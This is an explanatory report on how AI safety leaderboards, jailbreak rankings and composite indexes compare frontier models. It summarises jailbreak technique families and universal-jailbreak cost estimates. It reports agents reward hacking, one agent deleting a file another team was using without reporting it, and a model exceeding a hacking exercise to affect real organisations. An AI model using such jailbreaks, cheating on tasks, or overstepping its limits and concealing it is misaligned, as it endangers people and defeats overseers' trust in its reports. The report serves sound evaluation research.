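# How public safety reputations of frontier AI models form, and whether they hold up

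## What it means to call one model safer than another

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. The best-known ones include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People who buy, regulate or write about these models compare them on safety as well as ability, and over time each model acquires a reputation, such as being hard to misuse or being willing to help with anything. Most people who repeat these judgments have never tested a model. They rely on published test results, developers' reports about their own products, grades that outside groups give the companies, and the news.

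In 2024, there was little basis for comparing the safety of models because developers reported results on only a few tests, and not the same ones. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran five safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers) on 24 models for *HELM Safety*. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a firm that tests AI systems, held reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. Comparing models is still difficult because the tests measure different things, and "safer" can refer to any of them.

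### Five things "safer" can mean

In the simplest sense, one model is safer than another if it more often refuses requests for help with crimes. Researchers generally measure safety this way, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). By this measure alone, however, a model that refuses everything would rank as the safest. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, makes this point. The index therefore also tests models on harmless requests and deducts points for refusing them, which is called over-refusal.

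People whose harmful requests are refused may try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse, for instance by framing the request as role-play or encoding it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests direct requests and jailbreaks separately. Its "safety evaluation" sends a harmful request unaltered, and its "jailbreak evaluation" sends the same request in disguise and checks whether the model behaves worse. A model that does well on the first can still do badly on the second. An attacker has to get past the safeguards, meaning any measures that block harmful use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, lists the usual ones: training the model to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers.

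Prompt injection is a different problem because the attacker is not the user. Many models now work as agents that read web pages and e-mails, run programs and act on someone's behalf. An attacker can try to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The user has asked for nothing harmful, so the model's ability to refuse harmful requests from users offers little protection.

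An agent can also do damage when nobody attacks it. Gray Swan measures one form of this, reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to make a task look finished. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then closed the task without reporting the deletion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, although nobody had jailbroken it. A verbal refusal also doesn't show that an agent did nothing.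 In 29.5% of cases in tests by the evaluation company Arena, models had taken an action before they refused, as reported in 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026).

People also call a model safe because they think its developer is careful, and sometimes they have grounds. FAR.AI mentions a developer that delayed a launch until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards. Such a delay is evidence of how the company behaves, but not of how often jailbreaks work on the finished model, and models from one company can differ considerably. In the Gray Swan figures that Faisal gives, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and its Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%, while the best of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0%.

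These meanings of "safer" can rank the same models differently. On Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does better than Google's Gemini 4 Neon on three counts. A single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time against Astra and 5.7% against Neon. For biological weapons the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%, and for cheating as an agent 0.8% and 8.0%. But Faisal reports that the order reverses on prompt injection, where Google's newest models are among the strongest. Faisal gives no figures for them, so the size of the reversal is unclear, but a buyer whose agent will read strangers' e-mail should care about that ranking more than the others. A total score would not help this buyer, because, as *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out, two models with the same total can differ sharply on a specific behaviour.

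### Two models and a hundred harmful goals

Most jailbreak comparisons come from red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a systematic search for "vulnerabilities, limitations, or potential for misuse". Red teaming traditionally produced examples of failures, but it increasingly produces percentages.

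Suppose a team wants to compare model A with model B. It writes down 100 harmful goals, such as getting help with a phishing site, wraps each one in the same role-play story, and sends each once to both models. A judge then decides which answers count as successful attacks. The judge may be a person, a simple rule (does the answer contain a phrase of refusal?) or another AI model. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful goals on which the judge scored the attack as successful. The name is slightly misleading, since the rate counts goals rather than attacks. If the judge marks 12 of A's answers and 30 of B's as successes, A has an ASR of 12% and B an ASR of 30%.

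Is A safer than B? Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper by six Microsoft researchers, separate three claims that a quick "yes" would run together:

- A's number is lower. This is a descriptive claim. It is true, and it concerns these 200 answers only.
- A's number would also be lower on new attacks of the same kind. This is an inferential claim, which reaches from the attacks the team ran to the ones it did not run.
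- A is safer. This is an evaluative claim. It needs the inferential claim, and it also needs some reason to think that holding out against attacks of this kind is a fair measure of safety.

They compare this to a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures are facts about the patients in the trial. The claim that other patients would also do better on the new treatment is an inference, which needs at least a statistical test. Calling the new treatment superior is a judgment that also depends on side effects, and perhaps on price and who can get it.

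In the invented case, two equally resistant models would rarely end up 18 points apart on 100 goals by chance. Chouldechova and colleagues are concerned about a different kind of error, which remains however many goals the team adds.

### What an attack success rate estimates

To find that error one has to ask what the 12% is a measurement of. Chouldechova and colleagues answer with a threat model, a term they take from computer security. In general a threat model states what counts as harm, which harmful goals matter, and what the attacker can do. Theirs has three matching parts:

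- success criteria, written s: an ideal rule that says, for any goal and any response, whether the response really is the kind of behaviour the testers want to rule out;
- a goal distribution, written 𝒟: the whole population of harmful goals that matter, with some goals more common than others;
- conditions, written 𝒞: the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints, for example whether the attacker can develop attacks on the target itself or only on some other model.

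Once these are in place there is a definite quantity to measure, the true success probability α. For a single try at each goal,

α = Pr[ s(response, goal) = 1 ], with the goal drawn from 𝒟 and the attack made under 𝒞.

Nobody observes α. The team has a finite list of goals in place of 𝒟 and a judge J in place of s, and it computes

ASR = (number of goals on the list for which J(response, goal) = 1) ÷ (number of goals on the list).

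The ASR is thus an estimate of α, just as the survival rate in a trial is an estimate of survival among patients in general. Someone who compares 12% with 30% wants to compare α for model A with α for model B.

Chouldechova and colleagues think that many studies go straight from a vague idea of safety to a list of prompts and a judge, without ever defining what the resulting figure measures. A precise definition is not enough, though. They imagine a team that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". That definition is exact and the team could measure it without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

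### When two rates can be compared

The paper's central claim is that two conditions are together enough to make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two α's. In the trial, suppose the researchers compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients are alive after two years than after three, so the new treatment would look better even if it were no more effective. Enrolling ten thousand more patients would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this bias.

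Chouldechova and colleagues find that red teaming often compares attack success rates (ASRs) that were measured differently. Testers may allow one try per goal in one case and many in another, counting the goal as met if any try works. In Arena's tests, 凤凰网 reports, allowing five tries instead of one raised average compliance from about 15% to 28.8%. The goals may also differ. If a model has a higher ASR on "adult content" than on "hate", it may be weaker there, or the "adult content" prompts may have been easier to get through. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice exam in one subject and a graduate exam in the other. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts reflected what real users ask for, since the two rates would then describe how the model behaves in ordinary use.

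The second condition is measurement validity, which means each ASR has to be a good measurement of its own α. A poorly chosen list of goals can undermine it. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, which had reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities that OpenAI's policy forbids. They compared the category's ten prompts with the policy. Complying with one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Several asked only whether the model could do something forbidden. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Validity can also fail if the judge misclassifies one model's answers more often than another's.

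Running the same test in the same way on every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. The paper's appendix gives the example of a benchmark that is valid when used on the first version of a system. Months later, the developers train a new version on data that happens to include the benchmark, so comparing the two versions' scores is worthless even though the test procedure is the same. A fair comparison also sometimes needs different procedures. To measure toxic speech in Canada, for example, one would want a single definition but separate tests in English and French.

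The group's position has softened. Its 2024 workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, said that ASRs "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later paper says when they can be. The newer view seems better, because testers can often avoid the failures it describes by planning for them. It also doesn't challenge the use of red teaming to show that a model can be made to do something dangerous. Showing this requires no α, but it doesn't show that other models are any safer.

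Meeting both conditions supports only the inferential claim. Calling one model "safer" also requires α to be a reasonable proxy for safety, and there is room to doubt that it is. An ASR counts every success equally, whether the answer repeats a textbook or gives real help with a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, as reported by Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The test setting can also differ from actual use. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed use isolated exchanges of one question and one answer, which is not how agents typically work.

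### How the claims reach the public

Few people see these numbers in a technical paper. Some see them on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models, such as FAR.AI's or Arena's. Others see a composite index, such as the one from Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one score. Developers also report their own test results in a system card when they release a model, and commentators then go through it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, does this for Anthropic's latest card, which covers harmlessness, agentic safety and prompt injection separately. FAR.AI observes that developers have usually compared a new model with its own predecessor, and that comparison cannot show how the model compares with a rival. Outside groups also grade the companies themselves, and a model can easily get its safety reputation from its developer's grade.

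News coverage favours the single striking event. In July 2026 the Axios article *AI's alarming new skill* covered an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Further down, it mentions that every model the UK AI Security Institute had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Headlines vary in how much they convey about a test. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported Gray Swan's results under a headline that at least names the behaviour, cheating on complex tasks. A headline about FAR.AI's leaderboard conveyed less. FAR.AI had estimated that $58 was enough to develop, with its own toolkit, an attack that drew harmful information out of Grok 4.5 in every domain it tested. In the Russian trade press, Antipov (2026) reported this under the headline *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов*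 ("Instructions for making a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars").

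## How jailbreak leaderboards rank models

FAR.AI arrived at the $58 in Antipov's headline by assembling a set of attacks, trying them on four models with a list of harmful requests, using another AI model as the judge, and converting the results into a price. Anyone who runs a jailbreak leaderboard has to choose attacks, requests, a judge and a way of scoring. Operators choose differently, so first place may mean different things on different leaderboards.

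### The search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's leaderboard is about universal jailbreaks, single reusable attacks that work on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. An attacker who has one does not need to start again for each new question. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe how the group looked for them. They started with 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote many of these, because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate in public. The techniques do four different jobs:

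- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example inside a role-play or an unfinished document;
- 21 augmentations add pressure or context, such as a false claim of authority;
- 17 transforms change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image;
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

A variant consists of one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and sometimes a follow-up. More than 100 million variants are possible. The team drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the core strategies. An experienced red-teamer also assembled 500 by hand, and these broke the weaker models far more often. All the attacks were static, meaning the team fixed them in advance and did not adapt them to a model's answers.

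The team tried the variants on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the goals are technical requests that would be harmful whatever the reason for asking. The other half are less technical but openly malicious. A jailbreak has to work on about 75% of a domain's goals to count as universal, so it cannot qualify by working on only one half. Outside specialists reviewed the technical requests and disagreed about some in chemistry and explosives that might have legitimate uses. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, and its judgments agreed with human labels on 89% of a sample. An answer counted as a success only if it complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

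Running every variant on every goal for four models would have taken 2.16 million attacks. To save money, the team put each combination of variant, model and domain through three stages:

1. It tried eight goals and kept the variant if it worked on at least four.
2. It tried 24 different goals and kept the variant if it worked on at least 12.
3. It ran all 72 goals and counted the variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54, which is 75%. (Elsewhere Timm and colleagues give the rule as "greater than 75%".)

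This procedure probably loses few universal jailbreaks before the final cut-off. A variant with a true success rate of 75% would pass the eight-goal screen about 97% of the time. The final cut-off is stricter, so a variant that works on 50 of the 72 goals is not counted, even though it would be useful to an attacker.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These were the companies' flagship models in mid-July 2026, and all four companies have since released newer ones.

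Some of the difference between the models showed up without any jailbreak. The team sent each request ten times in plain words and counted the model as complying if any of the ten answers passed the judge. Grok complied with 15 of the 180 technical requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude with none. Grok could still recognise the requests as harmful when the team asked it to classify them, labelling or blocking all but one of the 360.

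Much of Claude's score comes from a filter in Anthropic's system that blocked every plain request before the model wrote anything. This is effective protection, but FAR.AI's test includes no harmless requests, so the results can't be used to tell whether the filter also blocks legitimate questions from chemists and security engineers.

### How the counts become dollars

The $58 is an average: the amount FAR.AI spent on random variants against Grok, divided by 63. The $278 for Gemini is calculated the same way, with 18 as the divisor. The totals, including failed attacks, were therefore roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

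Timm and colleagues see two weaknesses in this average. A real attacker needs one jailbreak, not dozens. And 63 jailbreaks may be slight variations on a few ideas, in which case the model has fewer holes than the count suggests. In an appendix they therefore estimate what it would cost a careful attacker to find just one. This attacker draws variants at random, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if it works on fewer than four. The attacker tests the survivors on 103 requests in total, enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence, and stops at the first variant that passes. The expected cost is

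cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (N ÷ W) × R

where

- c is the average price of one query to the model;
- s is the average chance that a variant passes the eight-request screen, so that 8 + 95s is the average number of queries per variant;
- N is the number of variants in the pool, and W is the sum of each variant's chance of passing both the screen and the longer test, so that N ÷ W is the average number of variants the attacker goes through;
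- R is a correction for redundant jailbreaks.

To calculate R, Timm and colleagues compare the variants in pairs. For each pair, they divide the number of techniques both variants use by the number that either one uses, leaving out any technique common to the whole pool. R is 1 if the successful variants share none of the remaining techniques. If ten equally successful variants are identical, R is 10 and the estimate is the same as for a single variant.

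Taken literally, this correction does not fit the hypothetical attacker. Someone drawing at random from a pool with ten copies of a working attack would find one of them about ten times sooner than a unique attack. The correction makes more sense as a guard against FAR.AI's own choices, since a pool that happened to contain many versions of one trick would otherwise make a model with one weakness appear to have many.

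These are the corrected estimates:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

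The choice of formula can change which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, lists a price of $24 for jailbreaking Grok in cyber, the lowest of any domain, based on a simple average. On the corrected estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search broke Grok. The corrected formula gives less weight to jailbreaks that resemble one another and to marginal successes, so either many of the cyber jailbreaks were versions of one another or many only just reached 75%.

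The entries above $14,200 had no successes, so W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace W with 3, following the statistical rule of thumb that if an event never happens in N tries, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 in N. After 1,000 failures, then, at most about three variants in a thousand are universal, and an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average.

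The $14,200 depends on how many variants FAR.AI tried, and a longer unsuccessful search would raise it. The same figure appears in all twelve empty cells, although the formula starts from each model's own price per query. It is best read as the limit of the test, and it does not distinguish Claude from GPT, or either of them from Grok and Gemini in biology.

FAR.AI gets its gap of "over a hundredfold" by comparing $58, a simple average, with a lower bound from the longer formula. Within the corrected table, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least 139-fold in chemistry and 69-fold in cyber. For Gemini it is 24-fold to 46-fold, and in biology there is no measured gap. These ratios are minimums, since the true cost for Claude and GPT could be far higher.

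The order of the models is more reliable than the cost estimates. Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs under many settings, and Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini. For example, an attacker who skips the eight-request screen would pay a median of $925 for Grok and $3,300 for Gemini, compared with $164 and $393 for one who uses it. All these calculations use the same results, so they show only that the ranking does not depend on how the costs are calculated. Different attacks might still change it. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, the group deliberately did not run the hardest possible test. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

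FAR.AI is a non-profit whose leaderboard does not advertise a product, but it has ties to the companies it ranks. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it reported that it had raised over $30 million and had red-teamed GPT-5, and that OpenAI and Google had fixed problems after its disclosures. It also showed the companies an unredacted version of the leaderboard report before publication so that they could correct errors. Timm and colleagues set out no policy on working for developers that FAR.AI ranks. The results show no sign of favouritism, since Gemini did badly even though Google had cooperated. But a developer that has already dealt with FAR.AI's attacks may be better prepared for the next round than others.

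### Attacks from a paid crowd

Unlike FAR.AI, which combined its attacks automatically, Gray Swan pays people to invent them. In its Arena, a series of public competitions, participants win prizes for getting models to break their own rules. Since September 2024, the company has held 19 of these challenges, tested 147 models and paid out more than $1 million.

Gray Swan keeps the models anonymous. If participants knew which model they were attacking, those seeking quick prize money would choose models with a reputation for being easy to jailbreak, and that reputation would affect the results. Participants can also read a model's answer, adjust their attack and try again.

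The Arena's main measure is the break rate per attempt, counting each message from a participant as one attempt. In the 24-model challenge that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

Unlike ASRs, these break rates are percentages of messages, not of harmful goals. A model could have a very low break rate and still fail on every goal if enough people kept trying. Participants also differ in their chance of success. In one set of Arena figures, covering 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, but only 1,179 of them got a break. Those people produced 157,308 breaks, or about 133 each on average. The rate therefore depends heavily on how many skilled attackers take part and how they spend their time.

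This is a minor problem within a single challenge, where the same crowd attacks every model, but a larger one when comparing challenges from different years. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that participants in the first competition could break open models from Chinese companies within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic usually lasted many hours but broke within about a day. The best attacker on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson thinks developers have made their models much more robust since then. He also says that attacking them now takes more technical skill, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. More robust models and fewer capable attackers would both lower the break rate, so the conditions of the attack, in Chouldechova and colleagues'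 terms, have changed along with the models.

Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. The company's researchers write fixed benchmarks, drawing on attacks from the Arena, and run each new model on them. For chemical and biological weapons, they report the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with results for 54 models. Competitors adapt their attacks to the model they are trying to break, but Gray Swan replays those attacks against later models without adapting them. A low score therefore shows that a model resists earlier attacks, which is easier than resisting someone who can adapt their attacks to it.

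Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. Chouldechova and colleagues could do the same kind of check on the prompts about political activities only because they could read those prompts.

Another reason to want such checks is that Gray Swan ranks its own customers and sponsors. Kahn reports that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, sometimes in private arenas where participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October 2026 contest. Gray Swan also appears to score a system of its own, since the tracker lists a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The company publishes an independence policy with its methodology.

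Being a customer has not guaranteed a good result. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the launch, ranks Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash last for reward hacking, with cheating in 62.8% of runs. But a developer that pays for private testing can see how Gray Swan's attackers work and train against them, which might improve its public score more than its resistance to other attackers.

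### Boards run by security vendors

Companies that sell protection for AI systems publish rankings too. F5 Labs, the research arm of the network security company F5, scores models monthly in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026). CASI, the Comprehensive AI Security Index, measures resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. ARS, the Agentic Resistance Score, covers multi-step attacks on agents. Higher scores are better on both, and the leading models usually score in the 90s. The boards show only the top ten, so a model can drop off while it is still being tested. In March 2026, for example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.44 on CASI when tenth place required about 86.

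F5 Labs updates the attacks as new ones appear. In October 2025, for example, it added a jailbreak that replaces suspicious words with guessing games. This keeps the test relevant, but it makes the monthly scores hard to compare. Four models that stayed on the CASI board from May to August 2026 scored as follows:

| Model | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
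| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |

All four scores fell in June and had recovered by August. Three companies are unlikely to have weakened and then repaired their models on the same schedule. This is especially unlikely for Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, because a downloaded copy does not change. F5 Labs most likely changed the attacks or the scoring. Its commentary nevertheless attributed the changes to the models, writing in June that the Qwen3.5 family had "posted the steepest family-wide decline".

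A model's rank can rise even when its score falls. Between May and June, GPT-5.4 Mini lost four points but rose from tenth to fourth because other models lost more or left the board. The archived CASI tables also show signs of careless record-keeping. The February 2026 table is identical to April's in all ten rows, while March's differs from both.

Some large changes in score probably reflect the models themselves. F5 Labs once scored Grok 3 at 17.94, and in April 2026 it scored Grok 4.20 at 89.61. It was unsure whether xAI had permanently changed the model or only rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On the newest board in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third with 93.31, behind two Claude models. That is a higher rank than FAR.AI's results would suggest for a Grok model.

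F5 describes the rankings as "powered by" AI Red-Team, its testing service, and aims them at businesses choosing a model. The company benefits when those businesses see AI security as a problem that needs constant attention, and rankings that change every month help create that impression whether or not the models have changed.

0DIN buys jailbreaks from the people who find them. *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark* (Figueroa, 2025) describes how this worked in July 2025. Researchers around the world submitted attacks, and 0DIN ran each one on all the models its programme covered. If an attack scored at least 70% on any of them, 0DIN paid the researcher. It then turned the attack into a probe, an automated version that its Scanner can run against any model. 0DIN ranked models by how few of roughly 450 probes worked on them. OpenAI's o4-mini came first with six, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 came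 fifth with 82.

By late 2026 the collection had grown to 1,697 probes. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* now give each model an ASR, defined here as the share of probes that succeed, not the share of harmful goals. The average over 26 models is 7.2%. GPT-5.4 has the highest rate at 36%, followed by Grok 4.20 at 34% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 18%. The rates are not all based on the same set of probes, since GPT-5.4's comes from 1,385 and Gemini's from 1,683.

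The way 0DIN collects attacks also affects the ranking. Under the 2025 rules, an attack earned a reward only after it had worked on at least one model, so the collection reflects where researchers looked for weaknesses as well as where the weaknesses are. If many researchers concentrate on one popular model, 0DIN will collect many attacks that work on it. A less popular model may look stronger only because fewer people have tried to break it. Gray Swan's anonymous competitions avoid some of this bias.

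0DIN publishes two rankings of model vulnerability on the same page, and they differ. GPT-5.4 ranks as the most vulnerable in the table of individual models. In the list of "most jailbroken model families" over six months, Grok is first and GPT is fifth, behind Google's Flash models and Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet. Both rankings can be correct, since a family includes models of varying strength, but OpenAI's critics and defenders can each quote the one that suits them.

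0DIN argues that its rankings can be trusted because they reflect "real attack attempts, not self-reported safety claims". This removes the bias of developers assessing their own models, but 0DIN still has an interest in promoting its own product, since the rankings advertise both its feed of exploits and the Scanner that runs them.

### From a board to a headline

The first headline about FAR.AI's leaderboard came from its own press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), which came out on launch day and led with the most dramatic ratio in the results. WIRED ran a story the same day, which AInauten News summarised under WIRED's headline, *It's Frighteningly Easy to Jailbreak Some Frontier AI Models* (2026). The word "some" matters because FAR.AI had broken two of the four main models it tested and failed to break the other two.

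*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstated the technical results when it claimed that the $58 attack worked on Grok in every domain. Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 figure for jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. Their random search found none that were universal in biology, and most of those it found worked in only one domain.

Antipov's headline about instructions for a nuclear bomb took the claim even further. The $58 figure is not specific to nuclear weapons, and the corrected estimate for the radiological and nuclear domain is $136. More importantly, Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and on topic but not whether they were accurate, so nobody showed that the instructions would work. Antipov is much more careful in the article itself, giving the counts for each model and explaining that finding no jailbreak does not prove a model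 completely safe.

Coverage of Gray Swan's tracker also lost information, because it focused mostly on reward hacking, one of the tracker's 17 benchmarks at launch. Faisal introduced it as a tracker that ranks models "on how often their agents cheat", although he mentioned the other benchmarks further down. InternetUA's headline, published the same day, is close to a word-for-word Ukrainian version of his. Gray Swan makes this selection easy by offering journalists separate press kits, with charts and data, for individual benchmarks.

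Reporters also turned results for particular models into results for companies. Cawley's headline at least limits the claim to OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models, while Faisal's says without qualification that the two companies' agents cheat "far less than rivals". Their models did take the first seven places in the table, but Anthropic's slightly older Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than the best Gemini 4 model.

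Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, instead distinguished open models from closed ones and added to the headline that open models were "faring worst". This is only partly true of cheating by agents. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse than any of them. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs.

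## How composite indexes turn many safety tests into one number

Reporters could turn Gray Swan's tracker into a story about cheating because Gray Swan publishes its benchmarks side by side and leaves readers to decide which ones matter. With a composite index, the developers decide this by choosing several tests and giving each a weight, and they publish one number for each model.

Gray Swan would have trouble combining its current results into one number, because it has not run every test on every model. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra contains 16 results and its report on Gemini 4 Neon only eight. Comparing the two models' averages would be unfair, because one average would cover twice as many tests as the other. An index needs results from the same tests for every model, and in 2024 few models had taken the same tests.

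### HELM Safety and the missing results

Before running their five benchmarks on 24 models, Kaiyom and colleagues checked which results already existed. Of 120 possible results, developers and the benchmarks' creators had published 17 for the current version of a model and another nine for an older version. Sixteen of the 24 models, including GPT-4o, had no up-to-date result on any of the five benchmarks. The best-covered benchmark had results for five models, four of them Anthropic's. An earlier survey that Kaiyom and colleagues cite had counted 102 safety benchmarks since 2018 but found only 12 in use on leading models, so the problem was not a lack of tests.

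HELM Safety filled in the whole table. Its benchmarks cover very different things:

- BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias.
- AnthropicRedTeam has 38,961 attacks from red-teaming exercises.
- XSTest has 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only sound dangerous.
- HarmBench has 321 harmful requests.
- SimpleSafetyTests has 100 requests that almost anyone would call harmful.

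There is no neutral way to combine the five benchmarks. Pooling all the questions would make BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam 99% of the total, while averaging the five scores would give each SimpleSafetyTests prompt as much weight as 585 BBQ questions.

The Stanford team kept adding models, and by version 1.17.0 the leaderboard covered 81, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, a page that analyses the individual answers. The lab marks both the XSTest benchmark and HarmBench as saturated, which generally means that models now do so well on a test that it barely distinguishes between them.

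A benchmark's name can also mislead. Kaiyom and colleagues chose HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaking techniques work. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains that the HELM leaderboard sends each harmful request in plain words, whereas the original test applies 16 kinds of attack to the requests and uses a different judge. A model could therefore do well on HELM's version and badly on the original.

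No single standard has replaced HELM Safety. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chat models under the name AILuminate. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that the grades are relative, cover only a fixed list of hazards, and rest on single artificial prompts. Artificial Analysis launched the newest composite, its Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. This index is easy to confuse with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade companies.

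### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis scored 56 models on five evaluations. Four are its own versions of public benchmarks: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal. The fifth, the firm's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether common jailbreaking techniques can get past a model's refusals.

The index score is a weighted mean of two rates from these evaluations. The refusal rate is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the compliance rate is the percentage of harmless requests that it answers. Artificial Analysis gives the refusal rate more weight because, it says, the harms involved are serious.

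The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones. This makes the test stricter, because a model that refuses to discuss anything about explosives can't make up for it by answering questions about cooking. Scale Labs created FORTRESS with a similar aim. It found that researchers often tested over-refusal separately from jailbreaks, which could make stronger safeguards seem to have no downside.

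The first version of the index covers these harms:

- offensive hacking;
- self-harm;
- child safety;
- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

Artificial Analysis describes these categories as almost universally condemned and without legitimate use. That is easier to accept for child abuse than for chemistry, where FAR.AI's reviewers disagreed, or for hacking, since security engineers attack systems as part of their job.

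The firm deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer in these areas is a matter of judgment. It left out data privacy because so much depends on context. It plans to add some of these later. The omissions make the score easier to defend, but they mean the score doesn't measure whether a model flatters its users or leaks personal data.

The index measures whether models refuse harmful requests, so it also misses harm that occurs without one. This gap is harder to justify, because the launch article begins with recent incidents in which models pursued a goal so persistently that they caused harm along the way. Nobody had made a harmful request in the case of the agent that deleted another team's file. Artificial Analysis calls the index "just a starting point" and lists malicious use of tools by agents for a future version.

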